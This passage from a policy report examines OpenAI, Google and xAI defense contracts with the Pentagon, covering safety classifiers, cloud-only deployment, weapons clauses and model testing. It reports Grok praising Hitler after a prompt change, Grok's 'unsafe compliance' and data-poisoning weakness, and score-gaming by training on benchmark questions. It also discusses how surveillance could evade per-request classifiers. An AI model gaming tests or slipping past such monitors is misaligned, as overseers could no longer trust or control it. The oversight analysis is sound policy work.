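OpenAI agreed to supply its models only through the cloud, not on edge devices, and not to provide models without safety training or with their "guardrails off". Most of its other safeguards depend on the cloud restriction, since a seller has little control over a model that runs on a device in the field.

#### The safety stack

OpenAI calls these safeguards its safety stack and says it keeps "full discretion" over them. The stack includes classifiers that OpenAI can run and update, and the company says they will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. The models' training is another safeguard. In a June 2026 reply to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) said it trains its commercial models to avoid facilitating critical harms, including mass domestic surveillance, and to reinforce human oversight. OpenAI has published little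 else about how the stack works on classified networks.

Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher giving his own views, argued in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) that the stack could prevent mass surveillance without being perfect, because such surveillance happens on a mass scale. For example, suppose a classifier has an independent 1% chance of recognizing each surveillance request. A program that sends a thousand requests would have less than one chance in 20,000 of escaping detection. A single request to pick a target would escape an equally weak classifier 99 times out of 100. So the stack may protect the red line on surveillance much better than the one on weapons.

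The calculation fails if all the requests look innocent for the same reason, as in an example from Barak's own post. He imagined an AI-staffed tax agency whose leaders order audits of their political enemies. Each AI agent might be well aligned and still have no way to determine why someone had selected the person it was auditing. A classifier that examined one file at a time couldn't detect the motive either. To catch such a program, OpenAI would have to look for patterns across many requests and have enough access to see them.

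#### Cleared engineers and researchers

OpenAI promised to send engineers with security clearances to help the government, and to keep cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". In discussions of weapons, that phrase often refers to a person who must approve an action before it happens. OpenAI's staff cannot do that for an organization as large as the Pentagon. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) pointed out that the Pentagon has over two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff. Cleared researchers could realistically study failures, improve the classifiers and object when they see misuse.

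That would still be valuable, since an alignment researcher without a clearance cannot look at classified work. But it depends on the Pentagon giving OpenAI's staff access to the sensitive cases. An expert in national-security law doubted that the Pentagon would, according to *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

#### Contract and law

The published contract language allows the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", the phrase at the center of the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. It then limits the system's use in weapons and other high-stakes decisions. For intelligence work, the contract requires compliance with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and other existing authorities, and rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. OpenAI says it can terminate the contract if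 the Pentagon violates the terms. OpenAI's remaining layer of protection is the law itself, but the law binds the Pentagon whichever company supplies the model.

On March 2, after public criticism, OpenAI announced additional language for its agreement with the Pentagon. The Pentagon must not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the department understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said it had been assured that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

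The language on purchased data looks like a real gain. Astral Codex Ten confirms that the law largely allows the bulk analysis of purchased data that worried Amodei, so a promise not to track Americans with such data goes further than a promise to obey the law. The language's weak points are the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that these words would let the department do as it liked and then call the result a mistake. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that officials would even classify AI-assembled dossiers on citizens as "surveillance". Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he is not neutral.

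When someone asked online whether the contract would let the Pentagon obtain or analyze commercially available data at scale, Mulligan replied that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do so. The Intercept contradicted her, citing a declassified 2022 intelligence report that described the government, including the Pentagon, acquiring such data. Her mistake matters because a negotiator who believes the law already forbids a practice has less reason to insist that the contract forbid it. Former Justice Department lawyer Alan Rozenshtein said OpenAI could clear up the confusion only by releasing the contract. Mulligan said she had no obligation to share its language.

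### Enforcement as a selling point

A usage policy restrains a customer who chooses to obey it, or who fears that the seller will learn of a violation and cancel the contract. OpenAI claimed that it would also be able to detect a forbidden use, and perhaps block it, without relying on the Pentagon's word. This claim is more precise than a general promise of responsibility, because a tester could in principle send the system forbidden requests and count how many got through. It is unclear whether outsiders can run such a test on a classified system.

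OpenAI contrasted its approach with that of other AI labs, which it said had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" in national-security deployments and relied mainly on usage policies. It named no lab, but the description fits Anthropic in important respects, since Anthropic relied on its contract to enforce the limits on Claude Gov. However, Anthropic had not removed every technical safeguard, because Claude Gov's training still limited what the model would do.

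OpenAI's record differs less from its rivals' than the charge suggests. Scientific American reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to loosen safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems. OpenAI has since offered vetted government users special cybersecurity models with fewer guardrails, according to CNN. In a contract document, the Pentagon sought OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", though OpenAI says it rejected this wording and that the final agreement does not contain it. None of this proves that OpenAI removed anything important from the classified version. A team defending a network may need answers that a company would reasonably withhold from unvetted users. OpenAI promised only not to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance, and it did not list which safeguards it considers key.

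A safeguard that the seller controls may also be a drawback for the military, because a classifier could block a legitimate request or an update could change the system's behavior at a bad moment. OpenAI's terms seem to give both sides final authority. The Pentagon may use the system for every lawful purpose, but OpenAI has full control over software that could stop a lawful use. The guest authors in Astral Codex Ten asked how these terms fit together and which side would prevail in a disagreement. According to a CNBC report recounted by The Intercept, Altman told employees that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the technology, which partly answers the question. If that authority extends to the safety stack, OpenAI's control over it is much weaker than advertised.

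In June 2026, NSPM-11 added to the pressure by barring companies from blocking or materially modifying such systems without the government's approval. The rule could cover OpenAI's updates to its classifiers, at least if an update made the system refuse requests it had previously answered. The Pentagon might approve such changes in advance, but OpenAI would then be sharing a power to update the classifiers that it had described as its own.

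In later statements, OpenAI is also more modest about what it can see. Its July 2026 principles for national-security work refer to highly sensitive environments where its visibility "may appropriately be limited". *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), which OpenAI published in August, adds that the company does not and should not oversee the government. The August statement is compatible with the February claim, because a company can check how people use its product without supervising the Pentagon. Limited visibility is harder to reconcile with that claim, because OpenAI cannot independently verify uses that it cannot see.

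### Does cloud-only deployment rule out autonomous weapons?

When asked whether the deal would let the Pentagon use its models to power autonomous weapons, OpenAI said it was confident this "cannot happen". It cited all its safeguards, but much of its argument relied on the fact that the agreement covers only models in the cloud. The company reasoned that fully autonomous weapons need a model on the device itself.

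Barak gave practical reasons to accept the premise. Militaries want autonomous drones largely because an enemy can jam the radio link to a remote pilot, and a drone that depends on a distant data center has the same weakness. He also thought a large general-purpose model was extremely poorly suited to guiding a weapon. He wrote in Windows on Theory that he had never thought cloud-based killer drones were realistic. He is probably right about small drones over heavily jammed battlefields.

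Jamming makes remote control unreliable in some places but not impossible everywhere. People already fly armed drones from far away, and Astral Codex Ten saw no reason why an AI in the cloud could not do the same. The Decoder, a technology news site, made a similar point about a drone that gets its targeting decisions from an OpenAI model through a server. OpenAI's restriction on edge deployment would not cover this drone because the model does not run on it.

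A weapon may not need a connection when it strikes. Suppose a model in a data center studies satellite images in the morning and selects 40 buildings. Software sends their coordinates to missiles, which fly there in the afternoon without further contact. If no person reviews the list, machines have both chosen and destroyed the targets, even though the frontier model ran only in the cloud. Jamming the model's connection during the flight would not have stopped the missiles.

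The Pentagon's definitions also depend mainly on the human operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The location of the computer does not settle whether a weapon is autonomous. OpenAI's argument holds for weapons that must make decisions with an onboard computer, but it leaves out weapons that carry out decisions made elsewhere.

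Anthropic had considered and rejected a similar compromise. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet citing The Atlantic, reports that the proposal would have kept Anthropic's models in the cloud, where they would analyze intelligence before an operation but not make decisions to kill. Anthropic concluded that the boundary between cloud and edge in modern military systems was "less a wall and more of a gradient". OpenAI accepted a comparable arrangement within hours.

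OpenAI can reply that it never relied on the cloud alone, since its safety stack and cleared staff are meant to stop remote misuse. But the important question is how the stack would handle an officer's request for a list of targets. Barak expected that OpenAI's models might eventually help people select targets, and called for very extensive testing of safety and reliability first. If the company allows such help, the stack has to distinguish a request whose answer a person will check from one whose answer goes straight to a weapon. The two requests might be worded identically, so OpenAI would need to see what happens to the answer, and it may not be able to.

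In July, OpenAI described more precisely what it would accept. Its principles rule out systems that identify, select and engage targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization" and limits set by people. Uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed" but require closer review. OpenAI says appropriate human judgment doesn't require a person to decide on every action the system takes, but people must make informed decisions about its use, including the type of target, the area and the duration.

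Under that standard, an officer might authorize a system to attack any armored vehicle in a certain valley for two hours, and the system would choose each vehicle itself. Amodei might count this as a fully autonomous weapon, depending on how much weight he gave the officer's order. The February red line, which bars any use "to direct autonomous weapons systems", seems to prohibit it. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says the February restrictions are consistent with the company's principles. That is true only if a weapon that operates within human-set limits does not count as autonomous, or if the model helps without "directing" it.

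### What the weapons clause adds

The contract is narrower than OpenAI's red line on autonomous weapons. According to the text OpenAI published, the Pentagon may not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The ban applies only where another rule already requires human control, so its scope depends on those other rules.

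The main one is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a policy issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (Department of Defense). It also requires evidence that a weapon performs reliably under realistic conditions. It does not ban autonomous weapons. When the Pentagon issued the 2023 revision, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters that the directive did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023).

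The directive leaves "appropriate" undefined. According to Astral Codex Ten, the US government has called it a flexible term whose meaning can vary between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon. The Pentagon therefore decides how much human judgment its own weapons need. It also decides how to label them. Some weapons that can operate fully autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous ones purely because of doctrine and policy, according to Just Security, a national-security law journal.

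OpenAI's clause applies where a rule requires human *control*, but the directive refers to human *judgment*. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that a commander exercises judgment by setting a weapon's task and limits, and that no policy requires anyone to control the weapon afterward. The clause would forbid almost nothing under that reading.

So on the day OpenAI signed, the weapons clause prohibited only what law or Pentagon policy already prohibited. The clause may still have some value because it makes the policy part of a contract. The Pentagon normally handles breaches of its own policies internally, but under the contract a breach gives OpenAI grounds to end the deal. This only helps if OpenAI learns of the breach and is willing to lose the customer.

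OpenAI's strongest answer is its claim that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so its systems would remain subject to those standards even if the government later relaxed them. If that's right, the clause could eventually forbid something that the law and Pentagon policy allow. Within days, Jeremy Howard and Luke Versweyveld considered this claim alongside the published clause in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026).

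The text only partly supports OpenAI. It cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023, but only in a sentence about verification and testing. The sentence about human control refers to law, regulation and policy without a date, and the opening permission covers all lawful purposes "consistent with applicable law". OpenAI officials said they had meant the law in force at signing. The guest authors in Astral Codex Ten and the legal expert they consulted considered that a highly unusual reading of such language.

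NSPM-11 ordered a rapid update of Directive 3000.09 by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) sent Hegseth a letter warning of the risks of a revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. Gallego was worried about the Pentagon's weapons in general, but both concerns correspond to parts of OpenAI's clause. OpenAI could point to the clause's dated reference and insist on the 2023 standard for testing. The part on human judgment refers to "Department policy" without a date, so OpenAI would have to persuade the Pentagon that this meant a policy the department had since replaced.

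## Google and xAI: what their defense offers promise

Google and xAI have promised the Pentagon much less about how their models behave. Google sold secure hosting and help with office work, although its researchers publish a great deal on AI safety. xAI sold capability, speed, low prices and a chatbot that its founder, Elon Musk, called truth-seeking. Neither company argued when it announced its deals that alignment work had made its model fit for classified use.

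### Google drops a pledge

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage as part of choosing targets. Employees protested, several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). The company then published AI principles in which it promised not to pursue weapons, or surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" (Jersey Evening Post, 2025).

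Google removed both promises in February 2025. In the company's blog post *Responsible AI*, senior vice president James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, who leads the Google DeepMind lab, gave several reasons for revising the principles. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into something as pervasive as mobile phones, and that governments and standards bodies had published common frameworks that companies could follow. They also saw a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to build AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

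Only the argument about competition explains why Google might take up defense work, and it doesn't explain why the company had to drop every limit it had set in advance. The post did not mention weapons, surveillance or the removal of any limits. Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. But it no longer ruled out any kind of military work, and would judge each project by whether its benefits substantially outweighed its risks.

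In the same post, Google announced an update to its Frontier Safety Framework, the procedures it uses to manage severe risks from its most powerful models. The update covered deceptive alignment, which Google described as the risk of an autonomous system deliberately undermining human control. A military buyer has obvious reasons to care about that risk, but Google presented its safety research and its interest in national security as separate news and did not argue that the research qualified it for national-security work.

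### Secure hosting and office work

Google Public Sector, the division that sells to governments, won its Pentagon contract in July 2025 alongside the other three companies. In *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, Kelly (2025) said the Pentagon could use Google's AI chips, its Agentspace software for AI agents, and its data centers across the continental United States. Google also had approval to host secret and top secret data on systems cut off from outside networks. Kelly promised "secure, scalable, and responsible AI solutions" but did not explain "responsible", the closest he came to a claim about the model's behavior.

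Google's main advantage was owning the chips, the data centers and the model. It already had its own accredited environment for reaching secret networks, whereas Anthropic had needed Palantir's. Having that environment matters to a buyer whose biggest obstacle is accreditation.

Google made a similar offer in December 2025, when Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work. Google Cloud (2025) promised that the service met Impact Level 5 security rules and that Google would never train its public models on the Pentagon's data. Staff could use Gemini to summarize policy handbooks or pull key terms from contracting documents. When chief executive Sundar Pichai praised Google's "secure and reliable systems", he was referring to the systems that host Gemini, not the model itself.

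Google's list of administrative tasks also included detailed risk assessments for operational planning. A mistake in a risk assessment could do far more harm than one in a handbook summary, and Google gave no error rate for either. The Department of War said that more than 1.7 million people had used the portal by the end of August 2026.

### Gemini on classified networks

On April 27, 2026, more than 600 Google employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse classified work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). An organizer argued that because classified work is opaque by definition, nobody at Google could make sure the military was not using Google's tools to profile individuals or target innocent civilians. Google signed the agreement at 4 p.m. the same day, according to a person familiar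 with the deal cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

According to the letter's organizers, Google had proposed contract language to prevent the use of Gemini for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. The Pentagon wanted to permit every lawful use. The agreement reflects both positions, but only the Pentagon's part seems to have legal force. It allows "any lawful government purpose" and denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). It also says that Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or such autonomous weapons, but experts told Nolan that this places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

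Unlike OpenAI, Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks (Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal group LawAI, thought the terms would require Google to remove any technical safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. He also warned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so other clauses might undermine its assurances. On the published evidence, though, Google gave up the control over safeguards that OpenAI had made its main selling point.

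Google defended the deal by describing how it would supply Gemini. The Pentagon would get access to Google's commercial models on "industry-standard" terms through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model. A spokesperson called this "a responsible approach to supporting national security" and named logistics, cybersecurity and translation among the uses. "Responsible" described how Google did business, so a buyer could not infer from it how well the model would perform.

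Two months earlier, after an internal ethics review, Google had left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware. In the 2025 blog post, Google said it would consider whether a project needed custom research or relied on general-purpose technology, which makes the two decisions easier to reconcile. Software that controls a drone swarm is custom military work, while Google sells access to Gemini to many customers.

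An anonymous DeepMind researcher drew the opposite conclusion, telling Nolan that the deal carried "huge risks" because Google was offering general-purpose models that it had not specifically trained or evaluated for surveillance or weapons. He has the better argument on reliability. Google may bear less responsibility for a use if it did not build the model for it, but the buyer also has less evidence that the model can do the job.

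Other DeepMind staff objected in public. Alex Turner, a research scientist who said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, dismissed its limits as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". His colleague Andreas Kirsch was "incredibly ashamed", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. They mainly objected to what the military might do with Gemini, so better test scores would not have resolved their concerns.

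Google sold the Pentagon some of its safety knowledge as training for officials. Contract documents that The Intercept obtained show that the company was to lead several seminars on "responsible AI" deployment.

### Grok for Government

xAI's main model is Grok, a chatbot that also posts on Musk's social network, X. After an update on July 7, 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in some of its responses, according to AFP's *Elon Musk's xAI inks Pentagon deal for contentious Grok chatbot* (2025). It also called itself "MechaHitler". A week after the update, xAI announced both Grok for Government and its Pentagon contract.

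In that announcement, xAI (2025) offered Grok 4, which it described as having "strong reasoning capabilities", along with search tools and custom models for national security. It said engineers with security clearances would help agencies install these products, and versions for classified networks would follow "soon". The company did not mention safety tests, alignment or limits on use. It offered cleared engineers, whereas OpenAI later promised the Pentagon cleared safety researchers as well.

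In September 2025, xAI offered Grok to federal agencies for 18 months at $0.42 per agency. The GSA (2025), which buys for much of the federal government, quoted Musk as saying that the company had the most capable AI models in the world and looked forward to working with President Trump to "rapidly deploy AI throughout the government". Google was offering Gemini for nearly the same price, $0.47, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s GSA seals major Google contract offering Gemini AI to agencies*.

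In December, xAI's *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025) added to the company's offer live information from X, which rivals could not easily match. xAI also promised "government-optimized" models for classified operations. Much of xAI's offer is easy to check. An agency can read the price on an invoice and compare Grok's reasoning with a competitor's on its own problems. Anthropic's claim that Claude was "uniquely suited" to sensitive work would be harder to check.

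#### Truth-seeking as a selling point

Musk has marketed Grok as "unfiltered" and "truth-seeking", according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025). This resembles an alignment claim, because alignment researchers try to train models to be honest. But Musk seems to have meant mainly political neutrality, in the sense that Grok would not withhold or soften an answer to be politically correct.

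The claim matched what the Pentagon said it wanted. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told SpaceX employees that "responsible AI" at the Pentagon now meant "objectively truthful" AI used securely and lawfully, Gizmodo reported. He also wanted systems free of "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026).

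Grok's behavior in July 2025 is evidence against the claim. Heidy Khlaaf, the weapons-safety expert who had criticized OpenAI's policy change, blamed a new system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each request. She said in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that xAI's staff had written the prompt to nudge Grok toward a specific view. If she is right, Grok's truthfulness depended on instructions the company could change overnight.

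xAI could reply that the public chatbot and the government product are different, and that the government version may have its own system prompt. That would be a good reason not to expect the same outbursts on a military network. It would also mean that the Pentagon needed separate evidence about the version it was buying.

The live data from X raises a similar concern. In *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, the Department of War said it expected the data to provide a "decisive information advantage". But foreign intelligence services can post on X too. An analyst who asks Grok about events in a port city may get a fluent summary of rumors that an adversary planted that morning, even if the model faithfully reports what people are posting.

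#### Warnings from inside the government

Government reviewers had concerns about Grok well before it entered classified systems. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) described several of them, mostly on the word of unnamed people familiar with the matter:

- In a classified review in November 2024, the National Security Agency found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with other models, including Claude.
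- Under President Biden, the Pentagon's AI office declined to use Grok. It thought that xAI's training data was hard to trace, that Grok's guardrails were weak, and that the company had not tried hard enough to break its own model in order to find flaws.
- A GSA team concluded that Grok's failures went beyond rare cases and reflected a tendency toward "unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations".
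- Recent testing found Grok more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which false or manipulated data corrupts what a model learns from.

The reviews themselves are not public, and the NSA's predates Grok 4. The GSA's finding matters most to a military buyer, because defense customers often want a seller to loosen its filters, and if it does, they get an unguarded configuration. The model's behavior then depends largely on its training, so alignment work would make a difference there.

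The same readiness to comply may be useful in some settings. Officials also found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which helps in war games, according to The Wall Street Journal. But a model that plays a ruthless enemy convincingly could still be a poor adviser to the commander facing that enemy.

#### Into classified systems

According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a former Pentagon contracting official said the xAI contract "came out of nowhere" after the Pentagon had been considering other companies for months. On February 9, 2026, six senators asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon had reviewed Grok's offensive output or compared Grok with other models before deciding to adopt it. They gave him until March 2 to answer (Office of Senator Jon Ossoff, 2026).

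By February 23, xAI had signed an agreement with the Pentagon for classified systems and accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic was resisting, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). In a March letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether the department had put Grok through any test and evaluation process and what would keep it from contributing to mistaken targeting decisions (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

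Unclassified use took longer. Hegseth had said in January that Grok would go live that month, but it joined GenAI.mil only on August 31, the same day as ChatGPT. By then SpaceX owned xAI, and the product was called Starshield AI. The Department of War described it as built for "secure, consistent enterprise use", gave market research and supply-chain management as examples, and welcomed another supplier so that it would not depend on one. The department did not explain the delay or report how consistently Grok had performed.

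### The two offers side by side

The table sorts the promises by what they would give a buyer. Neutrality here means freedom from political slant.

| Kind of promise | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Impact Level 5 on GenAI.mil; hosting approved for secret and top secret data; no training of public models on Pentagon data | Impact Level 5 on GenAI.mil; engineers with clearances |
| Capability | "industry-leading AI models" (Google Cloud) | "strong reasoning capabilities" (xAI); custom models; live data from X |
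| Cost | $0.47 for federal agencies | $0.42 per federal agency |
| Speed | "timely and seamless integration" of new models (Google Cloud) | rapid deployment across the government |
| Neutrality | None | "truth-seeking" |
| Alignment | "responsible", without explanation (Kelly) | None |

Google's silence about alignment is harder to explain than xAI's, because Google had research it could have cited. It may have judged that officials buying office software cared more about accreditation than alignment. It may also have seen that a company that advertises its judgment about safe use will have to defend that judgment when the customer disagrees, as Anthropic had to.

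### Leaving behavior to the buyer's tests

Both offers suggest a different division of labor from the one Anthropic and OpenAI proposed. The seller supplies a capable model and a secure place to run it, and the Pentagon finds out whether the model behaves well enough for each job.

There is a good case for leaving testing to the Pentagon, which knows its own tasks, holds the data for realistic tests, and has no product to sell. A seller that promises little about how its model will behave also avoids the charge of inconsistency that Anthropic faced.

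But the arrangement works only if the Pentagon does the testing. After the July 2025 awards, DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon's AI office what it had done to show that the four companies' models could be trusted. An official said the department was following "risk management practices" and would assess risks and opportunities during prototyping, but declined to say more.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, called this a missed opportunity. He was the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which later became part of that office. He thought the official should have said plainly that the Pentagon would work with each company to understand how it tested its models and tried to break them. When he ran the center, he kept sensitive details private but felt he owed people an account of its testing.

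Shanahan was happy for staff to experiment and did not claim that the Pentagon had done no tests, but he argued that operational use requires more confidence, which has to come from both the companies' own test results and the government's ability to run tests itself. So even a company that sells only performance and hosting would have to show the Pentagon what it knows about its model's failures. If a developer discloses that its model loses track of negations in long documents, the Pentagon's testers can look for that problem first instead of discovering it by chance.

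When DefenseScoop asked the companies about their work with the Pentagon, Google, OpenAI and xAI did not respond. Anthropic cited public leaderboards on hallucination and resistance to manipulation, but gave no details of tests done with or for the Pentagon. The three companies that did not respond may still have given the Pentagon information that they did not give the reporter.

Khlaaf was more pessimistic than Shanahan. She said that proper evaluation usually takes much longer than these awards had allowed, and that the Pentagon had recently halved the size of its operational testing office. She argued that independent assessment had long been a core requirement for military systems, and that public results suggested the four models would not meet the usual standard for critical military work.

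The Pentagon can test AI models, as it did with Claude, but the court that described those tests did not find that it had done the same for Gemini or Grok. Tests also protect users only if someone acts on the results. The NSA's review of Grok deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using it, according to The Wall Street Journal, but the department still signed a classified agreement with xAI.

Frequent updates make it harder for an agency to evaluate a model before using it. If, for example, an evaluation for intelligence work takes four months and the seller releases a new model every three, an agency that always installs the latest release will never use a model it has finished testing. The agency can keep the older version and give up some of the speed that Google and xAI advertise, or it can install the new one and trust the seller that nothing important has changed, even though a single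 update in July 2025 changed what Grok said about Hitler.

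## What the July 2025 Pentagon contracts asked of the four companies

In their July 2025 contracts, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to build prototypes for the Pentagon, brief and train its officials, and warn them about the risks of future models. The contracts provided for some of the help that a military buyer needs even if it tests models itself, because developers know most about how their models fail. Few of these terms were public until September 2026, when The Intercept reported on contract papers it had obtained through a lawsuit.

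### Four prototype agreements

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced the four awards together on July 14, 2025, although OpenAI's agreement had started a month earlier. Each company could receive up to $200 million to develop "agentic AI workflows" (CDAO, 2025). An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a series of steps instead of only answering a question. In a supply office, for example, an agent might detect that a spare part is running low, compare suppliers and draft the order. The award notices mention both warfighting and "enterprise" work, which roughly means administration, but Albon noted that the Pentagon did not say which missions the program would support.

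Officials wanted the companies' staff as well as their models. After the OpenAI award in June, they told DefenseScoop that access to "top tier talent" from such companies was critical for building the workflows. CDAO was also giving military commands access to commercial language models through other routes, including an Army-run workspace.

Each award is an other transaction agreement, which Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes as a flexible, legally binding way to fund research and prototypes without all the rules that govern traditional contracts. Those rules have deterred many developers of new technologies from bidding for defense work, though several administrations have tried to attract them, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026). For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*,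 Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms, who regarded the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its usual way of contracting. They preferred agreements they could negotiate, sign quickly and revise as the work went on. Traditional defense contracts tend to fix the requirements in advance, which suits language models less well because their abilities change every few months.

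A prototype can also lead to much larger sales. If the Pentagon awarded the prototype work competitively and the prototype succeeds, federal law allows it to sign a production contract with the same company without a new competition.

This flexibility makes the agreements harder for outsiders to assess. Ordinary government contracts contain many standard clauses that anyone can look up, but the parties to an other transaction agreement negotiate most of its terms, so an outsider has to read the agreement itself to learn what a company promised.

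### The ceiling and the money

The $200 million that news reports often cited for each of these contracts is a ceiling, the most the government may spend under the agreement. It can spend far less. The amount obligated, meaning the money the government has legally committed, is a better guide to spending.

The Pentagon initially obligated $1,999,998 to OpenAI. By March 31, 2026, a month after OpenAI's deal for classified networks, that amount had risen by one dollar and the contract's end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027, according to HigherGov's procurement record *HQ08832590012*.

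The other three companies each began with $1,999,998. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* lists that amount for Anthropic as of August 2025, with an end date in July 2027. The award notices reproduced in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025) and *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025) give the same figure for Google and AIQ Phase. xAI appears to have signed as AIQ Phase, since the date and wording of that notice match the others, the agreement's number comes directly after Anthropic's, and CDAO announced no fifth company.

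The known commitments total about $8 million, or 1 percent of the combined ceilings of $800 million. The government may have paid out less, because a commitment is a promise to pay. It may also have committed more since the summer of 2025, when the public figures for three of the companies were current.

These sums also exclude the companies' earnings from other military contracts. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, reported that OpenAI had a separate $3.5 million contract for "AI platform training" at the military's cyberwarfare command, about 75 percent more than the Pentagon had committed under the better-known agreement. Poulson added that "other transaction" agreements are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending website, so the real figures are easy to miss.

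The equal amounts are also relevant to whether a reputation for safety helps a company win a larger contract. Anthropic had made safety research part of its sales pitch, while xAI did not mention safety when it announced its award. CDAO gave both companies the same ceiling and, if AIQ Phase is xAI, the same initial commitment.

### Sharing information in both directions

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The pages include the four original agreements and later amendments, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept links to the documents on the group's website.

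The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", according to the papers quoted by The Intercept. All four agreements also allow the two sides to share information. The Pentagon may give the companies benchmark datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies, in turn, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief officials on how their models perform, how others use them and where the technology is heading.

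A benchmark is a set of test questions with agreed answers. An AI company normally has no access to realistic military benchmarks, so it cannot tell how often its model would misread an intelligence report or a maintenance log. With such benchmarks, a company could find and work on those errors. It could also train its model on the test questions, deliberately or by accident, which would raise the model's score without making it better at the job. The Pentagon would have to withhold some of the questions from the company to get an accurate result.

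Jack Shanahan, the retired general who criticized the Pentagon's silence about testing, wanted the Pentagon to learn from each company how it tested its models. The agreements gave the Pentagon an opportunity to do this because the companies pledged briefings on "frontier AI model performance". But the list of possible subjects also includes case studies and projections of future trends, and it is joined by "or", so a company could perhaps meet the obligation by presenting its successes and forecasts. The published passages don't require companies to disclose error rates or known failures.

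**Exercises and training.** Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were to take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated situation and decide what they would do. An exercise might begin with a model wrongly reporting a missile launch and test whether anyone checks the claim before it reaches a commander. The companies would also present at technical meetings and teach officials about the models.

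Some of this work was meant to change the models. The Pentagon hoped the exchange would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. All four agreements, including Google's, contain this wording. Google later defended its classified deal by pointing out that it was providing its commercial models on industry-standard terms, but it did not mention that its 2025 agreement had envisaged a closer collaboration.

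### Knowledge of AI risk as something to buy

The agreements also scheduled "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". In risk forecasting, a company predicts the dangers its coming models or features might bring. Threat ideation means thinking up ways someone could use them to cause harm, before anyone has tried. For example, a company might warn that its next model will probably be able to find flaws in a certain kind of software, which would give the Pentagon a few months to fix its own software.

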